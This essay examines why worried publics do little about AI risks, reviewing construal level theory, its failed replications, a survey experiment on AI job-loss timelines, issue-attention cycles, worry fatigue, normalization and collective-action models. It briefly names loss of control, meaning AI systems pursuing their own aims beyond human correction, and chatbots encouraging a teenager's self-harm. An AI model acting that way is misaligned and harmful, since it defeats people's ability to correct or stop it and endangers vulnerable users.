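Time discounting, which is distinct from construal level theory, means giving a cost or benefit less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Suppose a payroll clerk expects AI to cost her $10,000 in lost pay, and she discounts the future at 5% a year. If the loss is two years away, it weighs as much with her as losing $9,070 today, but if it is twenty years away, it weighs only as much as losing $3,769. Construal level theory is about how concretely she thinks about the loss. She might think about her mortgage and whether the hospital is hiring if it is two years away, but about "the future of work" if it is twenty years away.

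The difference matters because discounting always weakens the motive to prevent a later loss, while abstract thinking can strengthen it. A woman who thinks about AI in general terms may feel strongly that people should stay in control of their machines. When she thinks about it concretely, she may remember that she would need a babysitter to attend a meeting about it. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* argues that, according to construal level theory, making climate change feel closer should change what people base their decisions on, but should not by itself make them more willing to act. In two experiments, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their skepticism, and people who thought about it as near relied more on their fear. The theory therefore doesn't predict that people will fail to act on distant problems, though many people cite it to explain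 why nobody does.

### How far away the harms of AI might feel

The best case for applying the idea to AI is that some harms feel much closer than others. The harms include loss of control (AI systems pursuing their own aims without people being able to correct or stop them), job loss, and a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself.

| Harm | Time | Place | People | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
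| Loss of control | Unknown, perhaps decades away | Nowhere in particular | Everyone, including people not yet born | Experts disagree |
| Job loss | Within a few years, by some forecasts | The office or hospital in town | Coworkers, a daughter leaving college, perhaps oneself | Likely for someone, uncertain for any one worker |
| Chatbot harming a child | Now | The bedroom down the hall | Other people's children, perhaps one's own | Families have already sued over such cases, though the risk to any one child is small |

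A parent can picture the chatbot case in detail and knows what to ask for, such as an age limit. Loss of control is much harder to picture, and it is also much harder to say what a school board or a member of Congress should do about it now.

If distance matters, we would expect politicians to deal with the nearest harms first. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, draws on AI bills from the previous three years in American state legislatures. The bills concentrated on near-term issues, especially child safety and schools. Those about work mostly limited how employers could use AI to monitor, hire or fire people, and none addressed displacement on the scale that AI executives were predicting. This fits the distance view, but legislators might well have started with child safety even if every harm felt equally close, because child safety laws are easier to write and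 have fewer opponents than a plan for mass unemployment.

The theory might also explain why the same people can want guardrails and do nothing to get them. Someone answering a poll about whether safety standards are important only has to judge whether they are desirable, but if a neighbor asks him to come to a hearing on Thursday, he has to think about parking, dinner and whether he will understand the discussion. He may sincerely support the cause and still find a reason to skip every event. This account is appealing because it doesn't assume that anyone is in denial, but it depends on distance having a sizable effect on how abstractly people think.

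It also isn't clear how distant AI feels overall. Loss of control may seem far off in time, but a disaster that killed everyone would kill people as close to the respondent as their own children. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. Likelihood is a special case. People who think a catastrophe is very improbable have an ordinary reason to do less about it, so we don't need a theory of abstract thinking to explain why they do less.

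### Climate change already feels close to many people

By 2010, a common idea was that people neglected climate change because it felt distant. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon tested this idea in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012) by interviewing 1,822 people in Great Britain. About 53% agreed that climate change was likely to affect their local area, and 30% disagreed. Forty-one percent said Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few expected them to be more than 50 years away. Climate change seemed more distant to respondents in other ways, as about 46% thought it would mostly affect developing countries and 70% said its effects were uncertain.

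People who felt closer to climate change were more concerned about it and more prepared to use less energy. This supports the distance view only modestly. The researchers' overall measure of distance included doubts about whether climate change was happening and whether people were causing it, and those doubts are a reason not to save energy however close the problem feels. The survey also can't show whether the feeling of closeness came before the concern. People who are already worried may notice a flood in the next town that others forget. With other answers held equal, people who thought developing countries would suffer most were *more* prepared to save energy, perhaps because the imbalance seemed unfair.

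Other writers have cited the paper more than 1,300 times, according to Grist, an environmental news site, often as if it had found that most people see climate change as distant. Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist, told the site that the idea "just started living on its own." She and her colleagues Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and concluded that most people think climate change is happening now and nearby.

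The polls behind that conclusion vary more than one would guess from the review's title. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that in 12 of the 27 polls, a consistent majority thought climate change had reached their country and local area or would do so within a few years. In one poll, 76% of Americans said it was affecting their everyday lives, but in a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. People can evidently notice a problem around them without feeling that it has harmed them much.

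The experiments are stronger evidence against the distance view. As Grist reports, the review covered 30 studies of whether stressing that climate change is urgent and local led people to support environmental policies, donate money or adopt habits such as driving less. More than 80% of the studies found no evidence that it did. Advanced AI may well feel more distant than climate change, which people can blame for a hot summer, so the climate polls are weak evidence about AI. But the experiments suggest that making AI feel closer might not accomplish much either.

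In defense of the view, the messages in these experiments may not have made climate change feel closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues found that messages designed to reduce psychological distance did so inconsistently. Some of the 30 studies may therefore show only that reading a few paragraphs about local flooding doesn't change how close flooding feels. That would still be a problem for campaigners, who mostly have to rely on similarly short messages.

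Van Valkengoed adds that if campaigners keep repeating that most people see climate change as remote, readers may conclude that few others care and become less willing to act. That would add to the pluralistic ignorance that surveys have already found.

### Most attempts to replicate the theory have failed

Construal level theory seemed well supported when *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and Kochersberger, 2015) combined the results of the existing experiments. It found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking, and a similar effect on the judgments and behavior that should follow from it.

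The average effect across published experiments can be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones. In 2024, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the 2015 data with a statistical method meant to correct for this publication bias. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect of distance on abstract thinking was near zero. The literature also contained far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced. However, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction method can pull an estimate toward zero even if the effect is real.

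New experiments can avoid that dispute because researchers can commit to publishing whatever they find. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals, and 19 failed to replicate.

Calderon and colleagues organized the largest test, in which 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday activities, as in the 1998 study. The table below gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that greater distance led to more abstract choices, as the theory predicts.

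| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | A new home just outside the participant's city | A new home just outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| People | Someone similar to the participant | Someone of another age and gender, with other interests | No suitable study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving | A friend has a 5% chance of moving | No suitable study | 0.03 |

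Only the effect of time was reliably in the predicted direction, and Calderon and colleagues calculate that it added just a third of one abstract choice out of 19. The negative result for people seems to come from how the descriptions were worded. The abstract ones tended to sound nicer, and participants chose the nicer ones for people who resembled them. When the researchers adjusted for this, the effect disappeared.

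*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary by defenders of the theory, argues that many participants were inattentive or answering in a second language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the differences in distance were weak or confusing. It also reports an effect of time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study. Accounting for inattention doesn't restore the original result. When Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question, the effect of time was still 0.08 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The other objections are harder to dismiss, and the effect of time may be real. But unless it is many times larger than the laboratories found, it can't explain why tens of millions of worried people do nothing.

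The replications do not rule out the distance view. The 78 laboratories measured how abstractly people thought, but distance could discourage action in another way, such as through discounting. The farthest date they used was also only a year away, while AI forecasts often look decades ahead.

### Three dates for the loss of jobs

The most direct evidence on AI comes from an experiment by Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. In the experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different date for the arrival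 of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth, control group received no information about dates. Menon and Zhang assigned people to the groups at random, so any sizable difference between the groups' answers should be due to what they had read.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also said how worried they were about losing work and whether they supported government responses such as limits on automation and more funding for AI research. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which includes the article's abstract, also lists universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and funding for job retraining.

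Shorter timelines generally didn't increase either worry or support for the policies. If distance were the obstacle, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most eager for government help, followed by the 2030 and then the 2060 group. Taken together, the three groups who read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Only the 2060 date, the most distant, significantly raised worry about losing jobs.

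The 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group, and the other two groups were not, but this doesn't show that the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the 2026 group. The safer conclusion is that nearer dates did not clearly cause more worry than later ones.

The sample was large enough to rule out a big effect. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations 80% of the time. The study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Calderon and colleagues found for time.

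### Why the nearer dates made so little difference

One explanation is that people didn't believe the nearer dates. A nurse who read in March 2024 that AI would threaten the jobs of nurses and teachers by 2026 could see no sign of it at her hospital, while a forecast for 2060 was harder to dismiss. Menon and Zhang suggest this explanation, but they did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible. The forecasts had little effect on when participants expected automation to cost people their jobs, which supports the explanation. Someone who reads "2026" but still expects 2050 doesn't think AI is any closer. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that announcing an early date doesn't work, but it can't show what people would do if they believed the date.

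Another possibility is that a short text is too weak to change anyone's mind about policy. People form their views of government benefits over decades and are unlikely to revise them after a minute's reading. The forecasts did raise concern slightly when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, but the increase may have been too small to affect anything else.

The third explanation is that something other than distance holds people back. This explanation best fits the combined result, since people became more concerned without wanting different policies. Zhang had similarly concluded in a 2022 paper that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. The policies themselves may be part of the reason. A conservative accountant may fear losing her job to AI and still think a universal basic income is a terrible idea. Telling her that the danger is closer gives her no reason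 to like the proposal better.

Disbelief is the most convincing explanation for why an early date worried people no more than a late one. It explains the lack of change in policy views less well, because participants who read a forecast became more concerned but their policy views did not change. The experiment is therefore moderately strong evidence against the idea that simply hearing AI was coming soon would lead people to demand more of government. It is weaker evidence about mobilization, since supporting a policy in a survey is very different from campaigning for it. It also provides little evidence about existential risk, because the texts were about jobs.

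### What has changed since March 2024

It is now 2026, and AI has improved enormously, but the mass unemployment hasn't arrived. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found little sign in American employment figures, as of May, that AI was putting people out of work. Recent college graduates did have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but that had been true since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. It was reasonable to dismiss the 2026 date, and some people who did may now take the next early date less seriously.

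Warnings about AI have become more specific and now come from more prominent people. The essay cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published proposals for supporting people in such an economy. Some readers may find a forecast more credible when it comes from a company building the technology, while others may suspect that the company is advertising.

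The essay predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI, though it calls the figure arbitrary. It also cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. If so, a man might ignore forecasts but change his mind when his sister-in-law loses her job. Distance would matter after all, but people would need experience to reduce it, and local harms might spur them to act in the same way.

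A better experiment would first check whether an early date makes AI feel closer. Researchers could ask participants when they expect AI to be able to do their jobs, show them a forecast, and ask again. They could vary the forecaster separately from the date, so that some participants read a 2030 forecast from an AI executive and others read the same forecast from an economist with no stake in the industry. They could also vary the other three distances. One group might read about layoffs in its own occupation and county, and another about layoffs in a different occupation overseas, with the stated probability set at 10% for some readers and 80% for others. Loss of control would need its own version of the experiment, because results about jobs may not apply to it.

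The outcomes should include actions that take time or money. The study could give participants the chance to sign a petition, write to their representative, or donate part of their survey payment to a campaign. It could also ask them to rank AI against rent and health care, then ask again a month later to see whether any change had lasted. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people in each group, so the study would be expensive. But if participants came to believe that AI would take their jobs by 2030 and still signed no more petitions than anyone else, it would be hard to keep attributing their inaction to AI feeling distant.

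## The view that attention fades and the new becomes normal

The fading attention view holds that people alarmed by a forecast usually stop thinking about it, even if they still believe it, so campaigns that need people to stay interested for years seldom keep them. A woman who hears in March that AI will take her job by 2030 may believe it, lose sleep over it and tell her sister. By September her father is ill, her rent has gone up, and she hasn't thought about AI for weeks, though she would still tell a pollster that the forecast worried her.

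Other troubles may have drawn her attention away from AI. She may also have got used to AI, so that a story that would have shocked her in March now seems ordinary. This second change is normalization, and either change could happen without the other.

### Downs's five stages

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how attention fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an *issue-attention cycle*, in which a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds the public's interest for a short time, and then fades while still largely unsolved. He divided the cycle into five stages:

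1. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, the public notices the problem, often because of dramatic events such as the American riots of 1965–67. People are frightened but also confident that the country can soon fix it.
3. People then realize what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but people like having cars.
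4. Interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that the government created in the meantime mostly survive.

In the fourth stage, some people become discouraged, like those who feel powerless over AI, and others suppress thoughts of the problem, like Norgaard's Norwegians. Downs also claims that these reactions follow a period when the public was eager to act. If his account applies to AI, a 2026 survey of inactive people would find many who were ready to act in 2023.

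Downs also thought that a problem is usually far worse before the public discovers it than afterward. That makes the cycle less worrying, since interest fades from a problem that has already eased somewhat. AI would be an exception because the systems become more capable every year, so the public could lose interest while the danger was still growing.

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting how often the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. They found 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s, for instance, had 67% of the changes related to the environment and 54% of those related to energy. The number of changes fell after the peak, but in the five areas they compared, it stayed 66%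 higher on average than it had been before the peak. Downs had expected this lasting increase, because he thought problems that had been through the cycle would keep getting more attention than problems the public had never discovered.

The 66% figure is probably too high. Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, so the later period had more time to accumulate changes. Activity per year was still higher after the peak decade than before it in defense, international affairs and welfare, but in transportation it fell from about 2.2 changes a year to 1.8. These counts also measure attention only indirectly, because agencies can go on reorganizing long after the public has stopped caring.

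### Whether AI is the kind of issue that fades

Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. Those that did generally had three features, at least to some degree, and AI has some of them more than others.

One trait of problems prone to the cycle is that most people suffer much less from them than some minority does. In Downs's examples, such as poverty and unemployment, the minority was usually less than 15% of the population. The harm AI has done so far fits this pattern, since it has fallen on groups such as translators who have lost work and families who blame a chatbot for a child's death. The harm people fear is much broader. Mass unemployment could easily affect more than 15% of the population, and loss of control would affect everyone. AI may therefore be prone to the cycle until the damage is widespread.

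Another feature is that the arrangements causing the harm benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI clearly has this feature. Few Americans make their living from AI, but the owners of AI companies benefit from it and have influence, which is enough to meet Downs's condition.

The last feature is that the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Downs's example was the riots, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night and lost it when the coverage stopped. AI fits this description poorly, since companies release new models every few months, their executives predict mass unemployment, and films about murderous computers are much older than computers that can hold a conversation. AI regulation fits it better, because most Americans want safety standards but few would choose to watch a hearing about how to write them.

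The stages also fit AI unevenly. Alarm has come without much euphoria, since many Americans trust neither party to handle AI well. A large majority favors safety standards even if they slow development, so the public shows little sign of having reached the stage of weighing the sacrifices. Perhaps many of these people don't regard slower development as a sacrifice. If they would but haven't thought about it yet, support could fall when a politician explains what they would have to give up.

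### Competition for a limited number of places

An issue can also lose public attention without anyone tiring of it. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity". A front page has room for perhaps six stories, and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings in a year. A problem has to stay dramatic to keep its place. Success in one arena helps in the others, because reporters cover hearings and legislators hold hearings on what reporters cover.

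The result is a hierarchy of problems, which *Celebrity status* describes by quoting Geels and Penna (2015). A few problems reach celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view, and most get little. Among American voters in 2026, AI seems to belong in the middle group, below the cost of living and the war with Iran.

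If the war displaced AI, as Hilgartner and Bosk would suggest, AI should regain some attention when the war ends. If people got tired of AI or discouraged about it, as Downs would suggest, peace will make little difference. The autumn polls can't distinguish between these explanations because they were all taken in the same season, when many issues were competing for attention.

An issue that can't get public attention on its own can sometimes get it as part of another issue. Downs noted that parts of a faded problem may become attached to whatever problem has replaced it. A voter who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill is thinking about AI, but she would probably tell a pollster that her issue is the cost of living.

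### Worry can outlast attention

A stronger claim is that people run out of worry as well as attention. According to *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change*, the psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006 for the hypothesis that people can handle only so many bad things at once, so more concern about one should mean less about another. The hypothesis became popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about climate change seemed to give way to worry about money. If it holds for AI, someone who starts to worry about the price of gasoline should become less afraid of AI.

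The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test the hypothesis, since it frightened almost everyone at about the same time. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analyzed every link that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Before late March 2020, links mentioning climate change or global warming made up a median of 0.25% of each day's shares. From then until early August the median was 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so extra posts about the virus alone can't explain the smaller share. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, most of all in the western states, and then fell again.

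Worry about climate change was much steadier than attention to it. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet in a collection of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% afterward.

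School strikes and Australian wildfires in the year between the two surveys may have raised worry by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, partly because people who had heard of those events changed their minds no more than people who hadn't.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An early version of their study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found that people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. That version drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

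The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. It cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Armed conflict may be a closer parallel to the United States in 2026 than a pandemic is.

Surveys can also overstate how much people worry from day to day. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth preventing. A pollster who asks about climate change directs attention in the same way. The worry that Evensen and colleagues recorded in June 2020 may have been real while people were answering but mostly absent for the rest of the week. Likewise, the Americans who told Quinnipiac they feared for human survival may go months without feeling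 that fear and still report it sincerely when asked.

Fading attention would explain much of the inaction, even if people are neither in denial nor indifferent. People don't sign petitions about something that isn't on their minds, even if thinking about it would frighten them.

### Getting used to something one still notices

Normalization differs from fading attention because it can happen to things people see every day. A man films the first driverless taxi he sees, and a year later he is annoyed when one blocks his driveway. He still notices the taxis but no longer finds it remarkable that nobody is driving, and his surprise would not return if wars and pandemics dropped out of the news.

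The best measurements of normalization come from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, and compared that week's temperature with the average for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so they could test whether people who had already lived through unusual temperatures talked about them less.

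Unusual cold in a cold season prompted more tweets about the weather at first, but not in counties that had experienced it for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent of those years. The effect of unusual heat faded even faster, though the estimates for heat were less precise.

People might have stopped mentioning the weather because they had adapted to it, for instance by buying warmer coats. To check, Moore and colleagues used software to rate how positive or negative the wording was in tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the wording more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, which suggests that the weather still worsened people's moods after they had stopped remarking on it.

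Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting baseline to forecasts for the rest of the century, assuming very high emissions. The average year would be far warmer than in 1981–2010 but only slightly warmer than what people by then thought of as normal, and 26% of years would feel cooler than expected. They caution that floods, storms and fires may be harder to get used to than a warm week in March.

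If people judged AI by the same baseline, someone in late 2026 would compare it with the AI of 2018 to 2024. Today's systems should then seem astonishing, because the technology has changed so much since those years. But people may get used to AI much more quickly. An unusually cold third week of January comes at most once a year, so five years bring at most five encounters, while an office worker can use a chatbot five times in one morning. The weather study can't show whether adjustment depends on the number of years or the number of encounters, and for AI the difference is large.

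### A frozen lake and a rising temperature

People may also overlook a change because it is gradual. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same trend seems bigger when people see it as a series of either-or events. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. The researchers write in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that the town had escaped floods and wildfires, but the lake had stopped freezing and residents missed skating on it.

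In the first experiment, American participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one of two graphs covering 1939 to 2019. One showed the average winter temperature, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The underlying trends were equally strong. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 for the lake graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph. With data from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

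Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake graph rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw temperatures, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.54. At that size, the average person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than about 66% of those who saw temperatures. To find out why, the researchers ran follow-up experiments with 398 people. Seventy-three percent of those who saw the lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although the data had changed gradually in both cases. Participants who thought there had been a shift also rated the impact higher.

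This result is solid evidence about perception but not about action, since participants only had to give a rating. *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves the link between noticing and acting for future research.

News about AI already tends to come in either-or form, such as whether a system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That should make AI harder to overlook than a slowly warming winter. At work, though, AI often arrives gradually. A payroll clerk's software first corrects her spelling, then drafts her emails, and then does half of her reconciliations. Each change is small enough to ignore, and unless her employer lays her off, there may be no single day on which the software takes over her job.

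### Concern about AI since 2021

If alarm about AI were following Downs's cycle, or people were getting used to the technology, polls should show concern rising and then falling. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
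|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came in one jump of 14 points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, so sampling error could explain the small movements since 2023. The series looks most like a single rise that has lasted so far, because steady growth would have raised the figure every year and a cycle would probably have brought it down by now.

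Concern about AI also did not fall between June 2025 and June 2026, while the United States went to war and fuel prices rose. If people had a finite pool of worry, these events should have reduced their concern about AI.

Opinion may have changed in ways the flat line doesn't show. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Groups can also move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose to 51%. The change in who held the White House may explain the Republican drop better than the downward half of an attention cycle does, because boredom should affect both parties.

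Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern about AI is rising among young Americans. McClain (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Many of them were students or in their first jobs when chatbots arrived, so they have had ample opportunity to get used to AI.

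Fear about jobs has grown more clearly. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of American workers told Gallup they worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The share was 20% in 2025 and 13% in 2017, according to a report on the poll by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). The fear grew as much in the last year as in the previous eight. It was more common among people aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among those 45 and over (19%). The question is about technology in general, but AI is the obvious reason for a sudden increase.

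YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports growing concern in a September survey. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

These trends are all from the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries, but a single survey can't show whether concern outside the United States is rising or falling.

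The American polls are good evidence against a cycle of concern but weaker evidence against Downs, who was writing about attention. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell by more than half while worry hardly moved, so attention to AI could have risen and fallen several times since 2022 without affecting Pew's series. Researchers could check by tracking AI's share of news stories, web searches and social media posts month by month, as Spisak and colleagues did for climate change. A Downs cycle would appear as a peak followed by a long decline. In a ratchet, attention would drop after each peak but settle at a higher level than before. If attention depends mainly on competition from other issues, it should have dipped when the war with Iran began and should recover afterward.

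### Whether alarm wears off one capability at a time

Americans have had several years to get used to chatbots, and they are more worried now than they were at the start. This counts against simple normalization, in which people worry less about a technology the longer they live with it.

People could still be getting used to each new thing AI can do while growing more uneasy about AI as a whole. A high school teacher who was horrified in early 2023 that a chatbot could write a passable essay may now have students write essays in class and no longer worry about it. He may since have been alarmed by cloned voices, then by software that does a junior programmer's job, and got used to those too. Yet he may be more worried than ever about AI in general, because he has noticed that new capabilities keep arriving.

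In the weather study, people stopped commenting on unusual temperatures but still felt worse because of them. The parallel with AI is partial, because AI keeps producing new things to comment on.

Testing this would mean asking people about the same capabilities every year. If the teacher is typical, concern about AI that writes essays should fall after 2023 even as overall concern holds steady. The nearest thing to such a test is about medicine, and it doesn't support the idea. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Since 2022, young adults have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on patients' health. But medical AI has also become much more capable in that time, so they may be reacting to its new capabilities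 rather than to those it had in 2022.

If alarm does wear off one capability at a time, it should reduce slow kinds of action more than quick ones. The teacher might well sign a petition about cloned voices in the week he first hears one. If a campaign held its first meeting two months later, he would still be worried about AI, but he would be used to cloned voices and busy grading, so he probably wouldn't go.

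## The view that people see no way to act

Even if the teacher is still alarmed two months later and has no papers to grade, he may skip the meeting because he can't see what a dozen people in a library could do about some of the richest companies in the world. On the powerlessness view, people like him understand the danger well enough but stay home because they think going would change nothing, and they may be right.

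He could mean that the campaign has a chance but one more person won't affect it. Or he could mean that it would fail even if every worried person joined, in which case he lacks *collective efficacy*, the belief that people acting together can change an outcome. Seeing a packed hall might persuade him that the campaign could succeed, but it would also give him more reason to think that his joining wouldn't make a difference.

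### Why a worried person can reasonably stay home

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in the 1960s. A law that made AI safer would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed. A self-interested person will therefore help only if

p × B > C,

where p is how much her help raises the chance of success, B is what success is worth to her, and C is what helping costs her.

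A paralegal might think such a law would be worth $50,000 to her, because it would protect her job and make her a little less likely to die in a catastrophe. To go to a meeting, she would have to pay a babysitter $60. If each of a million possible volunteers would raise the law's chance of passing by one in a million, her expected benefit from going is 5 cents, so she stays home. Yet if all million went, the law would be certain to pass, and each of them would get a benefit worth $50,000 for $60.

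Frightening her more would barely help. Even if she came to value the law at $10 million, her evening would be worth only $10 to her, which is less than the babysitter costs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that this reasoning can stop a group from producing anything at all, in which case nobody is taking advantage of anyone else's work. The entry also quotes David Hume, who explained in the 18th century why large groups have more trouble cooperating than small ones. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he quits, but a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the rest. The paralegal might well join eight other parents who want their school to drop an AI tutor. If getting it dropped is worth $2,000 to her and her help raises the chance by five percentage points, an evening spent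 helping is worth $100 to her.

Olson's argument applies only to actions that require some sacrifice. It can't explain why only 1% of voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue in Echelon's poll, since choosing it required none. A lack of collective efficacy might explain that result, if people don't choose problems they think no politician can solve.

### Two offices with nearly the same fears

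Most people would rather be the hundredth person at a protest than the first, but Olson's paralegal ignores what other people do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Once that many have acted, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

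Imagine two offices, each with ten employees who are thinking of signing a letter against replacing staff with AI. Each employee's threshold for signing depends on how worried they are and how much they fear annoying their boss.

| Office | Thresholds | Average threshold | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

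In office A, the employee with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone. Her signature is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 1, their two signatures are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have signed. In office B, the employee with a threshold of 0 also signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so nobody else signs.

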